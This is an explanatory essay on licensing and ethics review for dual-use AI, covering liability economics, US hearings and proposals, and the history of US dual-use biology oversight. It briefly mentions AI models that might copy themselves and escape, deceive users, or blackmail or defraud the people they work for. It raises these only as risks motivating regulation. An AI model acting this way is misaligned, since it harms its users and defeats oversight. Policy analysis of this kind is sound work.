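# Governing dual-use AI development through licensing and ethics review

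## What is dual-use AI, and what do licensing and ethics review do?

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Licensing and ethics review are the two main ways of checking such work before it goes ahead. Licensing makes it unlawful for a developer to proceed without an authority's permission. In ethics review, a committee examines the proposed project and can ask for changes or, in some systems, refuse it. Both practices come from other fields. Governments have long required permission to run a nuclear reactor or sell a medicine, and universities have put medical and social research before committees since the 1970s. Both are awkward to apply to AI, partly because it is hard to say which AI is dual-use.

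An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital's security team repair its network or help a criminal gang break into it. The model does the same work in both cases and could produce the same list of flaws. Whether its use is good or bad depends on what people do with that list.

### Two senses of "dual-use"

Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, traces the term to export control rather than to science. In that original sense, an item is dual-use if it has both civil and military uses. The European Union's 2021 export regulation uses this definition, includes software and technology, and adds anything that could help somebody design, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. Hähnel objects that exporters can learn from this which goods count, but not what those goods have in common.

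The second sense, common in research ethics, is a moral one. The same result or technology can do good or serious harm, depending on what people do with it. (Biologists also work with a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, for research whose results someone could foreseeably misuse, with little modification, to cause serious harm.)

"Dual-use" can refer to military and civilian uses or to harmful and beneficial ones, and the two distinctions don't always match. An army that uses an AI flaw-finder to patch its payroll system is making harmless military use of it. A ransomware gang that uses the same tool to extort a hospital is a civilian user. An authority that asked only about military use would therefore overlook the gang's use, even though it is the harmful one.

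The civil-military definition of dual use is hard to apply to general-purpose AI because nearly everything such AI does has both civil and military uses. Hähnel's example is a pattern-recognition algorithm that could pick out military targets or, once adapted, cancer cells. Adapting that algorithm takes work, which an authority might notice, but a user can switch a general-purpose model from one use to the other by typing a different request. Taken literally, the definition covers every capable model, as well as every lorry, so it doesn't help an authority decide which models to check.

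The moral sense raises a different problem because people disagree about where the danger lies. Hähnel separates three positions. Determinists place it in the properties of the technology, intentionalists in the aims of its users, and social contextualists in the setting around it. He sides with the contextualists but borrows from the other two. An inspector would check different things under each position. A determinist would test how well the flaw-finder finds exploitable flaws. An intentionalist would vet the customers. A contextualist would check whether defenders get the model before attackers do and how fast hospitals install repairs.

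Developers may not know what they have built. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, notes that even leading developers discover new capabilities after they have trained and deployed a model, so a company could set out to make a programming assistant and end up with one that finds software flaws. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones objects to judging research in general by the researchers' intentions, since other people recombine and repurpose the results and nobody oversees the whole process.

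The case for licensing a dual-use model also depends on how much it adds to what people can already do. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers about dangerous pathogens with what a reader could find by browsing Wikipedia, and judged the pointers substantially similar. Their comparison concerns the chatbots of that time and doesn't establish how much later ones add. Still, the same consideration applies to any model. For example, a flaw-finder that only repeats what attackers' existing tools find is dual-use in both senses but hardly worth licensing.

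### Where a check can go

Smith divides the making of a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) into three stages: assembling the hardware, training, and deployment. A licence could be required at any stage. But deployment covers several different events, and projects are planned before anyone assembles the hardware, so a finer division gives six points where one could be required.

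1. The research proposal. Somebody plans to build a flaw-finder, and a committee reads the plan before the expensive computing starts. The committee has only a description to go on.
2. The training run. Training is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities from data. An authority could require permission to start one, or to host one. In Smith's illustration Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre and OpenAI a separate licence to train a model there.
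3. Internal use. A trained model works from the day training ends. The developer's own staff can point the flaw-finder at any software they like, months before a customer sees it.
4. Release of weights. The weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and whoever holds them holds the model. Once a developer posts them online, anyone can download and alter them, and the developer has no practical way of calling them back.
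5. Public access. Here the developer keeps the weights and lets customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. It can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns and cut a customer off.
6. End use. The rule falls on the person who uses the model and on the purpose. A bank may scan its own code with the flaw-finder, and may not scan a competitor's.

A model need not pass through all six. Some developers never release weights, and some release them without offering any service of their own.

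The stage at which a model is checked determines which risks the check can catch. Smith warns against relying on deployment checks alone, because a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured data centre during training and bypass deployment licensing. Internal use leaves a similar gap. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI modelled on aircraft certification, lists unsanctioned deployment inside the company among the main difficulties its own scheme would face.

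Christina Montgomery of IBM told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that AI should be regulated at the point where "technology meets society", with different rules for different risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that a rule about uses could work, because the same AI tool could produce a funny joke or something like election fraud, and she did not see how the rule would distinguish them. Her doubt has some force for an AI tool that finds flaws in code, since a request to examine a piece of code can look the same whoever sends it. A rule about end use can still make it illegal to exploit those flaws to break into a system, but the law in most countries already does that.

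### Five kinds of check

Proposals for checking AI mention registration, audit, licence, approval and ethics review, but do not always distinguish between them. A quick way to tell which one a proposal means is to look at what happens when the reviewer objects to what they find.

Registration requires developers to notify an authority of an activity, but they don't have to wait for its permission. The maker of the flaw-finder sends in its name, some facts about the model and perhaps the intended use, and continues working. A government can fine a company that fails to register.

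An audit is an independent assessment against a standard. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as AI systems' capacity to be independently assessed for compliance with ethical, legal and technical standards throughout their life. An auditor might check the maker's claim that the flaw-finder refuses to attack systems the user does not own. The auditor reports the findings, but someone else has to act on them. Audits can exist without a licensing requirement. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*, describe a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" that combines reporting duties for frontier developers with mandatory third-party audits.

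A licence is an authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority can attach conditions to the licence and can withdraw it. For example, a company might hold a licence to train large models for as long as it keeps the model weights secure and reports accidents.

Approval regulation applies to a particular product and requires its developer to satisfy a regulator with evidence before taking the next step with it. *Certified Safe* adds that the evidence comes from experiments on the product itself, and proposes that the regulator decide once before training and again before deployment. In aviation, regulators license pilots and approve aeroplane designs.

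Licences and approvals are similar, since both are permissions that the law requires, and many authors call both of them licensing. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, for instance, describes a licensing regime as one that needs a dedicated agency and either eligibility criteria or standards for evaluating models before they reach the market. Eligibility criteria are part of licensing in the narrow sense, while evaluation standards are part of approval.

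In an ethics review, a committee examines the written plan for a proposed project. The best-known example is the institutional review board, which must approve research on human participants at an institution. The committee can ask whether the project is worth doing at all, which a safety regulator may have no power to ask. Its power to enforce its decision depends on the institution backing it. A university can bar a researcher who ignores the committee from a laboratory, but a company that funds its own research may not need any committee's approval.

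| Check | Who decides | When | On what evidence | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nobody; the developer notifies an authority | Before the activity or soon after it starts | Basic facts about the developer and the model | No |
| Audit | An independent assessor, who reports findings | At any stage, once there is something to examine | Documents, tests and access to the system, set against a standard | Only if a law, licence or contract gives the findings that effect |
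| Licence | A public authority | Before the activity, and again if the authority reviews or withdraws it | The applicant's competence, security and safety practices | Yes |
| Approval | A regulator | Before each controlled step with one product | Experiments on that product | Yes, for that product |
| Ethics review | A committee, often at the researcher's institution | Before the project starts | The research proposal | In some systems; in others the committee can only advise or ask for changes |

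In practice, governments combine these measures. An authority can use a register to identify who should be applying for a licence, and an audit can supply evidence for an approval.

### Where the proposal came from

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and Joshua Fox, then a research associate of the Singularity Institute, made an early proposal for ethics review of AI. Their journal article *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012–13), expanded from a 2011 conference paper, proposed AI research review boards modeled on those that examine medical research. Experts in AI would sort each research proposal. Narrow work, such as software for sorting mail or checking spelling, could go ahead. Work that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with flexible, general ability at or above the human level) would face restrictions ranging from supervision to limits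 on funding to a complete ban. The flaw-finder shows how much depends on sorting proposals correctly, since it is a narrow tool on paper and the boards would presumably have let it through.

Licensing reached a wide audience at the 2023 hearing where Montgomery spoke. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed three of the five checks there. He wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. Requiring such tests amounts to approval. He told Hirono that the licence was meant for future systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, not the models of that day. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the US Food and Drug Administration's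 review of medicines, and for an agency that could recall a product afterwards.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing in a one-page framework for AI legislation. The text published by Senator Blumenthal's office would have companies "register with an independent oversight body" if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. It also refers to licensing requirements and companies "seeking licenses", so registration here means something much stronger than notification. Developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. A September 2024 copy of AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the framework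 as a proposal that had not become law.

Altman's own emphasis had shifted by May 2025, when he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

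## Why require permission in advance instead of penalties afterwards?

If an AI model causes harm, the people harmed can already sue its developer, and governments can fine or prosecute. Developers who expect to be penalised have a reason to prevent harm, and they can decide how to do so without asking permission. A licensing requirement applies to every developer in its scope, including those who would never have hurt anyone. So anyone who proposes licensing needs to explain why the threat of penalties afterwards isn't enough.

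The usual explanation comes from the economics of accidents. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the Harvard law and economics professor Steven Shavell compared safety regulation with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. He named four considerations for choosing between them: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

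Liability is well suited to felling a tree in one's own garden. The owner knows the tree better than any official could, the neighbour knows whom to sue for a crushed garage, and the owner can probably pay. Courts need to act only if the tree hits something, whereas an inspector would have to visit every garden. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell contrasts such accidents with nuclear accidents, asbestos and drugs with harmful side effects. In those cases, the losses can exceed the firm's assets, and a patient with lung cancer may never find out whether the cause was a workplace, an X-ray or neither. Shavell thinks it makes rough sense to regulate those activities heavily, as governments do, and to leave accidents like the falling tree to liability.

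### The firm's calculation

In Shavell's model a firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when the firm chooses the x that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

A firm that causes harm can't pay out more than it owns, and it pays nothing if the victims don't sue. Unless a lawsuit is certain and the firm could pay for all the harm, it will spend too little on precautions.

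Suppose a company has trained a powerful AI model that finds software flaws, and there is a 1% chance that thieves will steal it and do $100 billion of damage. Better security would cost $300 million and cut that chance to 0.2%. (These figures are invented.) That reduction of 0.8 percentage points is worth 0.8% of $100 billion to society, or $800 million, which is far more than the security costs.

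But suppose the company has assets of 20 billion. It can't lose more than that, so the security is worth 0.8% of 20 billion, or 160 million, to the company. It would be paying 300 million to save 160 million. Its managers could know the exact risk, be certain they would lose in court, and still leave the model badly guarded.

The table shows how much the same security is worth to the company, in millions of dollars, for other asset levels and other chances that the company has to pay.

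| Company's assets | Certain to pay | 50% chance of paying | 25% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 160 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 billion | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 billion or more | 800 | 400 | 200 |

The company buys the security only where the figure is above 300, which happens in three of the nine cases. More generally, its assets (capped at 100 billion) multiplied by its chance of paying must exceed 37.5 billion. Companies as rich as Google and Microsoft belong in the bottom row, where the decision depends on whether victims can make them pay. A start-up would not buy the security even if victims were certain to win.

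The calculation leaves out reputation and the fear of prison, either of which could persuade managers to buy the security anyway. It also leaves out what licensing would cost society in inspections, paperwork and delay. The security is worth 500 million more than it costs, so if licensing costs more than that, requiring a licence just to get the security would be a mistake, even though liability has failed. Society would also bear those costs whether or not the theft happened, and there was only a 1% chance that it would.

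### Harm that nobody can trace

A developer may be unlikely to pay damages even when the harm is obvious. A hospital that loses its records to a ransomware gang may never learn which AI model, if any, helped the gang find a way in. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the loss, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). If the gang could equally well have used any of three companies' models to find the flaw, each company is about 33% likely to be responsible and none of them pays.

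Courts could instead make each company pay in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the harm. That restores the incentive to take care, provided the courts can work out the likelihoods. Courts can also raise damages to make up for the cases where firms escape paying. If firms that cause harm pay only half the time, Shavell's remedy is to double the damages when they do. This helps only if the firm can pay the larger amount. A company with 20 billion in assets could pay no more than that, whether the damages were 100 billion or 200 billion.

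Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, base their case for licensing on more ordinary harms. They write that commercial AI has already harmed vulnerable people in foreseeable ways, and that those people had few and sometimes no opportunities for redress. Quality control before deployment, they argue, would often reduce such injuries and sometimes prevent them. In an earlier paper, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they proposed that the law presume a high-risk model unlawful until its developer shows that it is not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. Regulators would start with the most troubling practices of the largest firms and reach smaller firms later, if at all.

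Shavell's third consideration, that the injurer may never be sued, can favour checks in advance even when his second, that the injurer may be unable to pay, does not. Someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects may not know that a program made the decision, and if she does, her loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, so the company may never have to pay even though it easily could. This is a good argument for checking systems that make decisions about people before firms use them. It is a much weaker argument for requiring a licence to train a general-purpose model, since nobody knows at that stage which decisions customers will use it for.

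### Options between a lawsuit and a licence

A government could require the developer to insure itself for the full 100 billion. A company with 20 billion in assets has little reason to buy that much cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of it would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. If the cover were mandatory, an insurer that charges the expected loss would ask for 1 billion dollars without the better security and 200 million with it, so the company would save 800 million in premiums by spending 300 million on security.

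This works only if the insurer can see whether the company has installed the security. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the company's own assets are no longer at stake, so compulsory insurance makes the company less careful. Shavell notes that a government may then do better to forbid liability insurance. An insurer that can see everything begins to resemble a licensing authority, since a developer that no insurer will cover can't lawfully operate.

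*Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare*, a study of environmental protection, compares compulsory full insurance with regulation by an agency that industry may capture. Either can be better, depending on factors such as the cost of extra care and how much it reduces the chance of an accident.

Shavell discusses two other remedies. A minimum-assets rule would keep out firms that couldn't pay, but it would also keep out some whose work is worth more than the risk it creates. Under a tax equal to the expected harm, the company would pay 1 billion without the security and 200 million with it, which a company with 20 billion can afford. The tax authority wouldn't have to wait for an accident or find the culprit, but it would have to know the probabilities, which are very hard to estimate for AI.

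Disclosure rules, the mildest of these options, make developers report incidents and publish test results. They don't make a company richer, but they can make harm easier to trace. In the table, raising a $100 billion company's chance of paying from 25% to 50% raises the value of the security from $200 million to $400 million, which is enough for the company to buy it. No amount of disclosure would lead the $20 billion company to do the same. Incident reporting and outside audits also let the government learn about the risks without drastically increasing its capacity, according to Stanford HAI.

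### Regulating uses instead of development

At the 2023 Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery argued that rules should apply to the uses of AI. This remains the main alternative to licensing AI developers. It leaves developers free to experiment, and existing law already punishes many harmful uses.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules about use can't deal with the distinctive risks of frontier models. A model that tends to deceive people probably acquired the tendency in training, and its users have little ability to detect it. Rules about use make even less sense when the user is the victim, for instance if a model blackmails or defrauds the person it is supposed to be working for. The stolen flaw-finder raises the same difficulty, because the thieves won't obey the rules even if all the developer's customers do.

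Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute the common view that rules about use are the lighter option. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required many businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan read it to mean that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that decides who sees the ad. But this objection is to one bill's broad definition of a decision, and a narrower bill could avoid it. They accept that impact assessments may be reasonable where a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on loans or claims.

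Ball and Ramakrishnan don't favour regulating individual models either. Many proposals cover a model once its training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, for example any that spends more than 1 billion dollars a year on advanced AI research and development. An authority could ask about careless vetting of staff, stolen research secrets and internal use of models, which rules about a single model's properties would miss. Their proposal need not involve a licence, since it leaves open what the companies would have to do.

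### Competition and open models

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, object that a licence would protect large developers from competition and fail to stop malicious ones, who would train models without a licence. To catch them, an authority would have to monitor data centres, and more of them as training became cheaper. Training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of mid-2023, took 60 days to train on 384 chips, which Narayanan and Kapoor estimate cost under a million dollars. They conclude that licensing would provide a few years' delay at most.

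A handful of licensed companies would supply models to everyone else. A security flaw in one model would expose thousands of apps, and every employer might reject the same jobseeker because they all used the same screening model.

The complaint that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control is hard to reconcile with the complaint that anyone can train a capable model cheaply and in secret. Both could still be partly true if law-abiding start-ups stayed out of the market while criminals carried on. How bad that would be depends on what the licensed models cost to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems in 2025 at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of US firms building them at five to ten, which is few enough for an authority to keep track of.

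A licensing body can't keep track of everyone who later matches the first developers' results. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion would cost $10 million two years later. So a licence can delay the spread of a capability but can't prevent it, and the value of the delay depends on how people use the time. For a model that finds software flaws, the delay could be very valuable, because defenders can repair software in the meantime.

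Lawmakers could spare small firms by setting a high threshold, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's 1 billion dollars of annual spending. This answers much of the competition objection but is hard to reconcile with the argument from liability. A start-up with 1 billion dollars in assets would value the security in the worked example at 8 million dollars at most, because it can't lose more than it has. A high threshold therefore exempts the firms that liability deters least. Exempting them is safe only while they can't build anything capable of such harm, and falling costs shorten that period.

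Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raised the competition objection again in May 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering pre-release vetting. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb compliance costs that would deter a start-up, and that firms which must meet the same requirements end up with similar products. He would rely on developers to police themselves, with lawsuits as a further incentive. His example is Anthropic, which found in its own tests that its Mythos model could identify and exploit security weaknesses throughout the digital economy. Without any government order, it withheld the model from the public and gave a small group of companies access so that they could improve their defences.

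Mythos is evidence that one company restrained itself. It says little about the next company, and a lawsuit is a weak threat to a company that couldn't pay. Nor did holding the model back keep it secure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) points to a case of unauthorised access to Mythos as proof that serious incidents can happen whether or not a developer releases a model. That counts against relying on self-policing, but it also supports Smith's warning against relying on deployment checks alone. The letter calls pre-release gates "necessary but insufficient" and asks for incident reporting alongside them. (In August the administration reportedly settled on an unpublished framework that is voluntary in name only, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.)

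Besides adding costs, a licence could carry conditions that would in practice ban developers from releasing models openly. An authority might require licence holders to watch for abuse and cut off abusers, which a developer usually can't do once a model's weights are online. The developer also can't keep the safeguards in place, since removing them often takes very little computing, as Ball notes.

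Preventing the release of open models would sacrifice real benefits. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, though he thought this could change. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits would uncover risks better than a few licensed firms, though they grant that open models need guardrails of their own. But no later penalty can undo the release of a model's weights, so an authority would have some reason to require permission for that step even if it required permission for nothing else.

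### What a regulator can know

Lyons also doubts that an authority could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Researchers can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on a nearly endless range of requests. He asks how a government programme could certify a model as safe when its own developers can't predict when it will make things up. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, see similar obstacles to copying the regulation of medicines. The product a regulator would be approving is hard to define, and the harms are too uncertain to have reliable probabilities.

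But this kind of uncertainty weakens liability too. The firm in Shavell's model responds to the threat of a lawsuit because it knows how much harm it might do. In an extension of the model, the regulator has information about the risk that firms lack, and regulation does better than liability if firms greatly underestimate the danger.

Governments have some information that AI developers lack. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends that evaluators consult intelligence agencies, whose classified information may bear on whether a model is safe to release. The US government also has some experience with testing through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their models for testing since 2024. The James Madison Institute sees this as evidence that voluntary testing is enough. Whether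 or not it is, the testing gives the government some knowledge to build on if it starts requiring permission.

An authority can require particular precautions, such as the security in the worked example, and check that the developer has taken them. It doesn't have to certify that the model is safe or know the exact probabilities. The security is worth its cost to society if it lowers the chance of the theft by more than 0.3 percentage points, but the company with 20 billion dollars would need a reduction of more than 1.5 points. If the reduction is between those two figures, the company has no financial reason to take a precaution that would benefit society.

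A regulator that can't tell firms apart will still make mistakes, because it must set the same requirement for all of them. In Shavell's numerical example, the harm that parties might cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single rule requires each to spend $86.12 on care. That is right for a party that might cause $55,000 of harm, but too much for safer parties and too little for more dangerous ones. Liability alone does better than this rule when each party has $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, but worse when each has $60,000 and a 50% chance.

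Shavell's main conclusion is that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. When parties have 80,000 dollars in assets and a 90% chance of being sued for harm they cause, the regulator can lower the spending on safety it requires to 70 dollars, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous parties spend more than that. When they have 60,000 dollars and a 50% chance of being sued, the threat is too weak to make anyone exceed the requirement, so it has to stay at 86.12 dollars. An AI licensing authority could likewise keep its requirements modest where liability already made developers careful. For developers that couldn't pay for the harm, it would have to set the right requirements without help from liability.

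This combination depends on firms remaining liable after they have met the standard. Under Ball's proposal, by contrast, developers could opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies and in return gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. The richest developers, for whom liability works best, would gain the most from that protection because they have the most to lose in court.

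## What does the oversight of dual-use biology show?

For about fifty years, biologists in the United States have had to submit some experiments for review before starting them. Most of these reviews are conditions of federal grants, so a researcher who skips one risks losing her funding but usually doesn't break the law. That makes the system closer to ethics review than to licensing. The government has rewritten the rules several times, mostly in response to events the old ones couldn't handle.

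### Accidents, misuse and bird flu

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried about accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, for example by using sealed cabinets or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, based its 1976 Guidelines on this principle.

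The Guidelines rely on institutional biosafety committees, which review an institution's work with recombinant genetic material. Institutions that NIH supports must register a committee and report any changes to it annually (NIH, 2026). The committee mainly considers whether researchers can do an experiment without infecting themselves or their neighbours, and is largely not responsible for what others might do with the published results.

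Misuse became the more urgent worry in 2001, when somebody posted anthrax spores to US politicians and journalists. In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. The government set up a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005 on the committee's advice, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The board could advise on experiments but not forbid them.

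The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity faced its hardest case in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. More than half the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. Health officials might use the results to learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses, but somebody might also use them to start a pandemic. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, it reversed that recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published in full that year.

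The board was deciding too late, because the altered viruses already existed and other scientists had read the drafts. Publishing a censored version would also have raised the question of who could see the rest. The National Academies explain that details cut from a paper can fall under export control, so a scientist may need a licence to share them with a foreign colleague. In April 2012 the government rewrote the board's charter and removed its role in reviewing specific experiments.

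### Lists, and then outcomes

The government's next rules moved the check to the start of a project. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded for dual-use research of concern, and a 2014 policy required the same of the institutions doing the work. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, explains that institutions were involved because they know their own research best. It describes the scope as 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. Institutions could choose to review other work, but without federal oversight.

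Lists like these are easy to apply, but a dangerous project can easily fall outside them. The 15 agents included Ebola and highly pathogenic bird flu but no coronavirus. A plan to make a coronavirus more transmissible would have matched one of the seven kinds of experiment but none of the agents, so the policies didn't require anyone to review it.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Funding resumed in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or more deadly. Under that framework, a department committee had to review a project before NIH could fund it if reviewers could reasonably anticipate that the project would produce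 such a pathogen, whatever organism it started with.

The 2024 policy combined the two approaches. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that the policy's highest-priority category covered experiments that could enhance a pathogen's pandemic potential, regardless of which pathogen the researcher started with. But on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it.

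The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. According to the University of Maine's research compliance office, NIH announced that it would end support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest.

The replacement took more than fourteen months. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include resistance to useful drugs, greater transmissibility, a wider range of hosts and the re-creation of an extinct agent.

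These seven outcomes closely follow the experiment categories of 2012. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of such experiments, traces most of them to the Fink report. The new policy drops the list of agents, and a project that matches the definition now loses its funding instead of getting extra supervision. Wain-Hobson concludes that the policy prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

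The new system was not fully running by late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, gives agencies 90 days (until 18 October) to create a review body and 120 days (until 17 November) to publish guidance. Elsewhere the policy itself allows 180 days for guidance, which would move that deadline to January 2027. In late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still told researchers to watch for the guidance and described the flagged projects as paused. A project that NIH suspended in May 2025 and hadn't cleared by then had been on hold for a year and a half. NIH's timetable matters more than other agencies' because NIH funds most of the research covered, as an article published by COGR, an association of research institutions, noted about the 2024 policy.

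### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to know whether H5N1 can become resistant to a new antiviral drug. She would expose the virus to the drug in a high-containment laboratory and record which mutations let it survive. (The proposal is invented.)

Under the 2014 policy, she would have had to send the project to a committee at her university, because highly pathogenic bird flu was on the list of agents and drug resistance was on the list of experiments. If the committee judged it to be dual-use research of concern, the university would have written a plan for reducing the risk and sent it to the funder for approval. She could have gone ahead once the plan was in place.

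Under the 2026 policy, a researcher starts by considering the possible outcomes of her project. Before she applies for a grant, she must decide whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, potentially dangerous gain-of-function research or neither, and confirm her answer in writing. A project counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood" and the consequences could be serious. It doesn't count if the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely.

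Her answer is not obvious. She is looking for resistance, so she arguably "seeks" a listed outcome, which would make the project ineligible for funding if the consequences could be serious. But the policy also states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and a company developing an antiviral needs to know how quickly resistance appears. She could also reply that she expects only mutations already common in wild viruses, in which case the project may not need review. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

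Let's say she chooses "potentially dangerous". Her university must have an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who have no conflict of interest and enough life-science expertise to judge such research. The policy encourages the university to add members of the local community and of its biosafety committee. She and the committee write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, and another university official certifies that the application is truthful.

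If the funding agency is interested, she and the committee then write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The United States Government requires the plan to change the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, and guards and passwords don't count as a substitute. She might propose using a weakened strain, or the viral protein that the drug attacks instead of the whole virus. The plan also covers cybersecurity, laboratory access and advance warning to journals.

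The agency forwards everything to a single federal review body, whose members must include experts in virology-related fields, security, law enforcement and ethics. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security, and the funding agency then decides. If the researcher gets the grant, the university's committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan.

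If the weakened strain unexpectedly became more transmissible, the researcher would have to stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. This duty addresses a problem that Smith raised about AI, where developers find new capabilities after training. An advance review can't catch what nobody foresaw, but it can require researchers to stop if something unforeseen happens. A comparable condition on an AI licence would require a developer to stop using a model and report the finding if tests revealed a listed capability.

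### Who decides what gets reviewed

The weak point in this procedure is its reliance on the virologist's own answer. She knows more about her work than the reviewers do, and a "yes" delays it by months and may end the project. The policy therefore tries to deter a false "no" with penalties. She and her university could both lose ongoing grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a legal summary, also lists possible liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who obtain its money by false statements.

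The review body may also audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Even if it audits the full 25% at random and catches every false answer it checks, a researcher who submits three dishonest proposals has a 42% chance that none is audited (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A penalty as severe as five years without grants could still deter most people at those odds.

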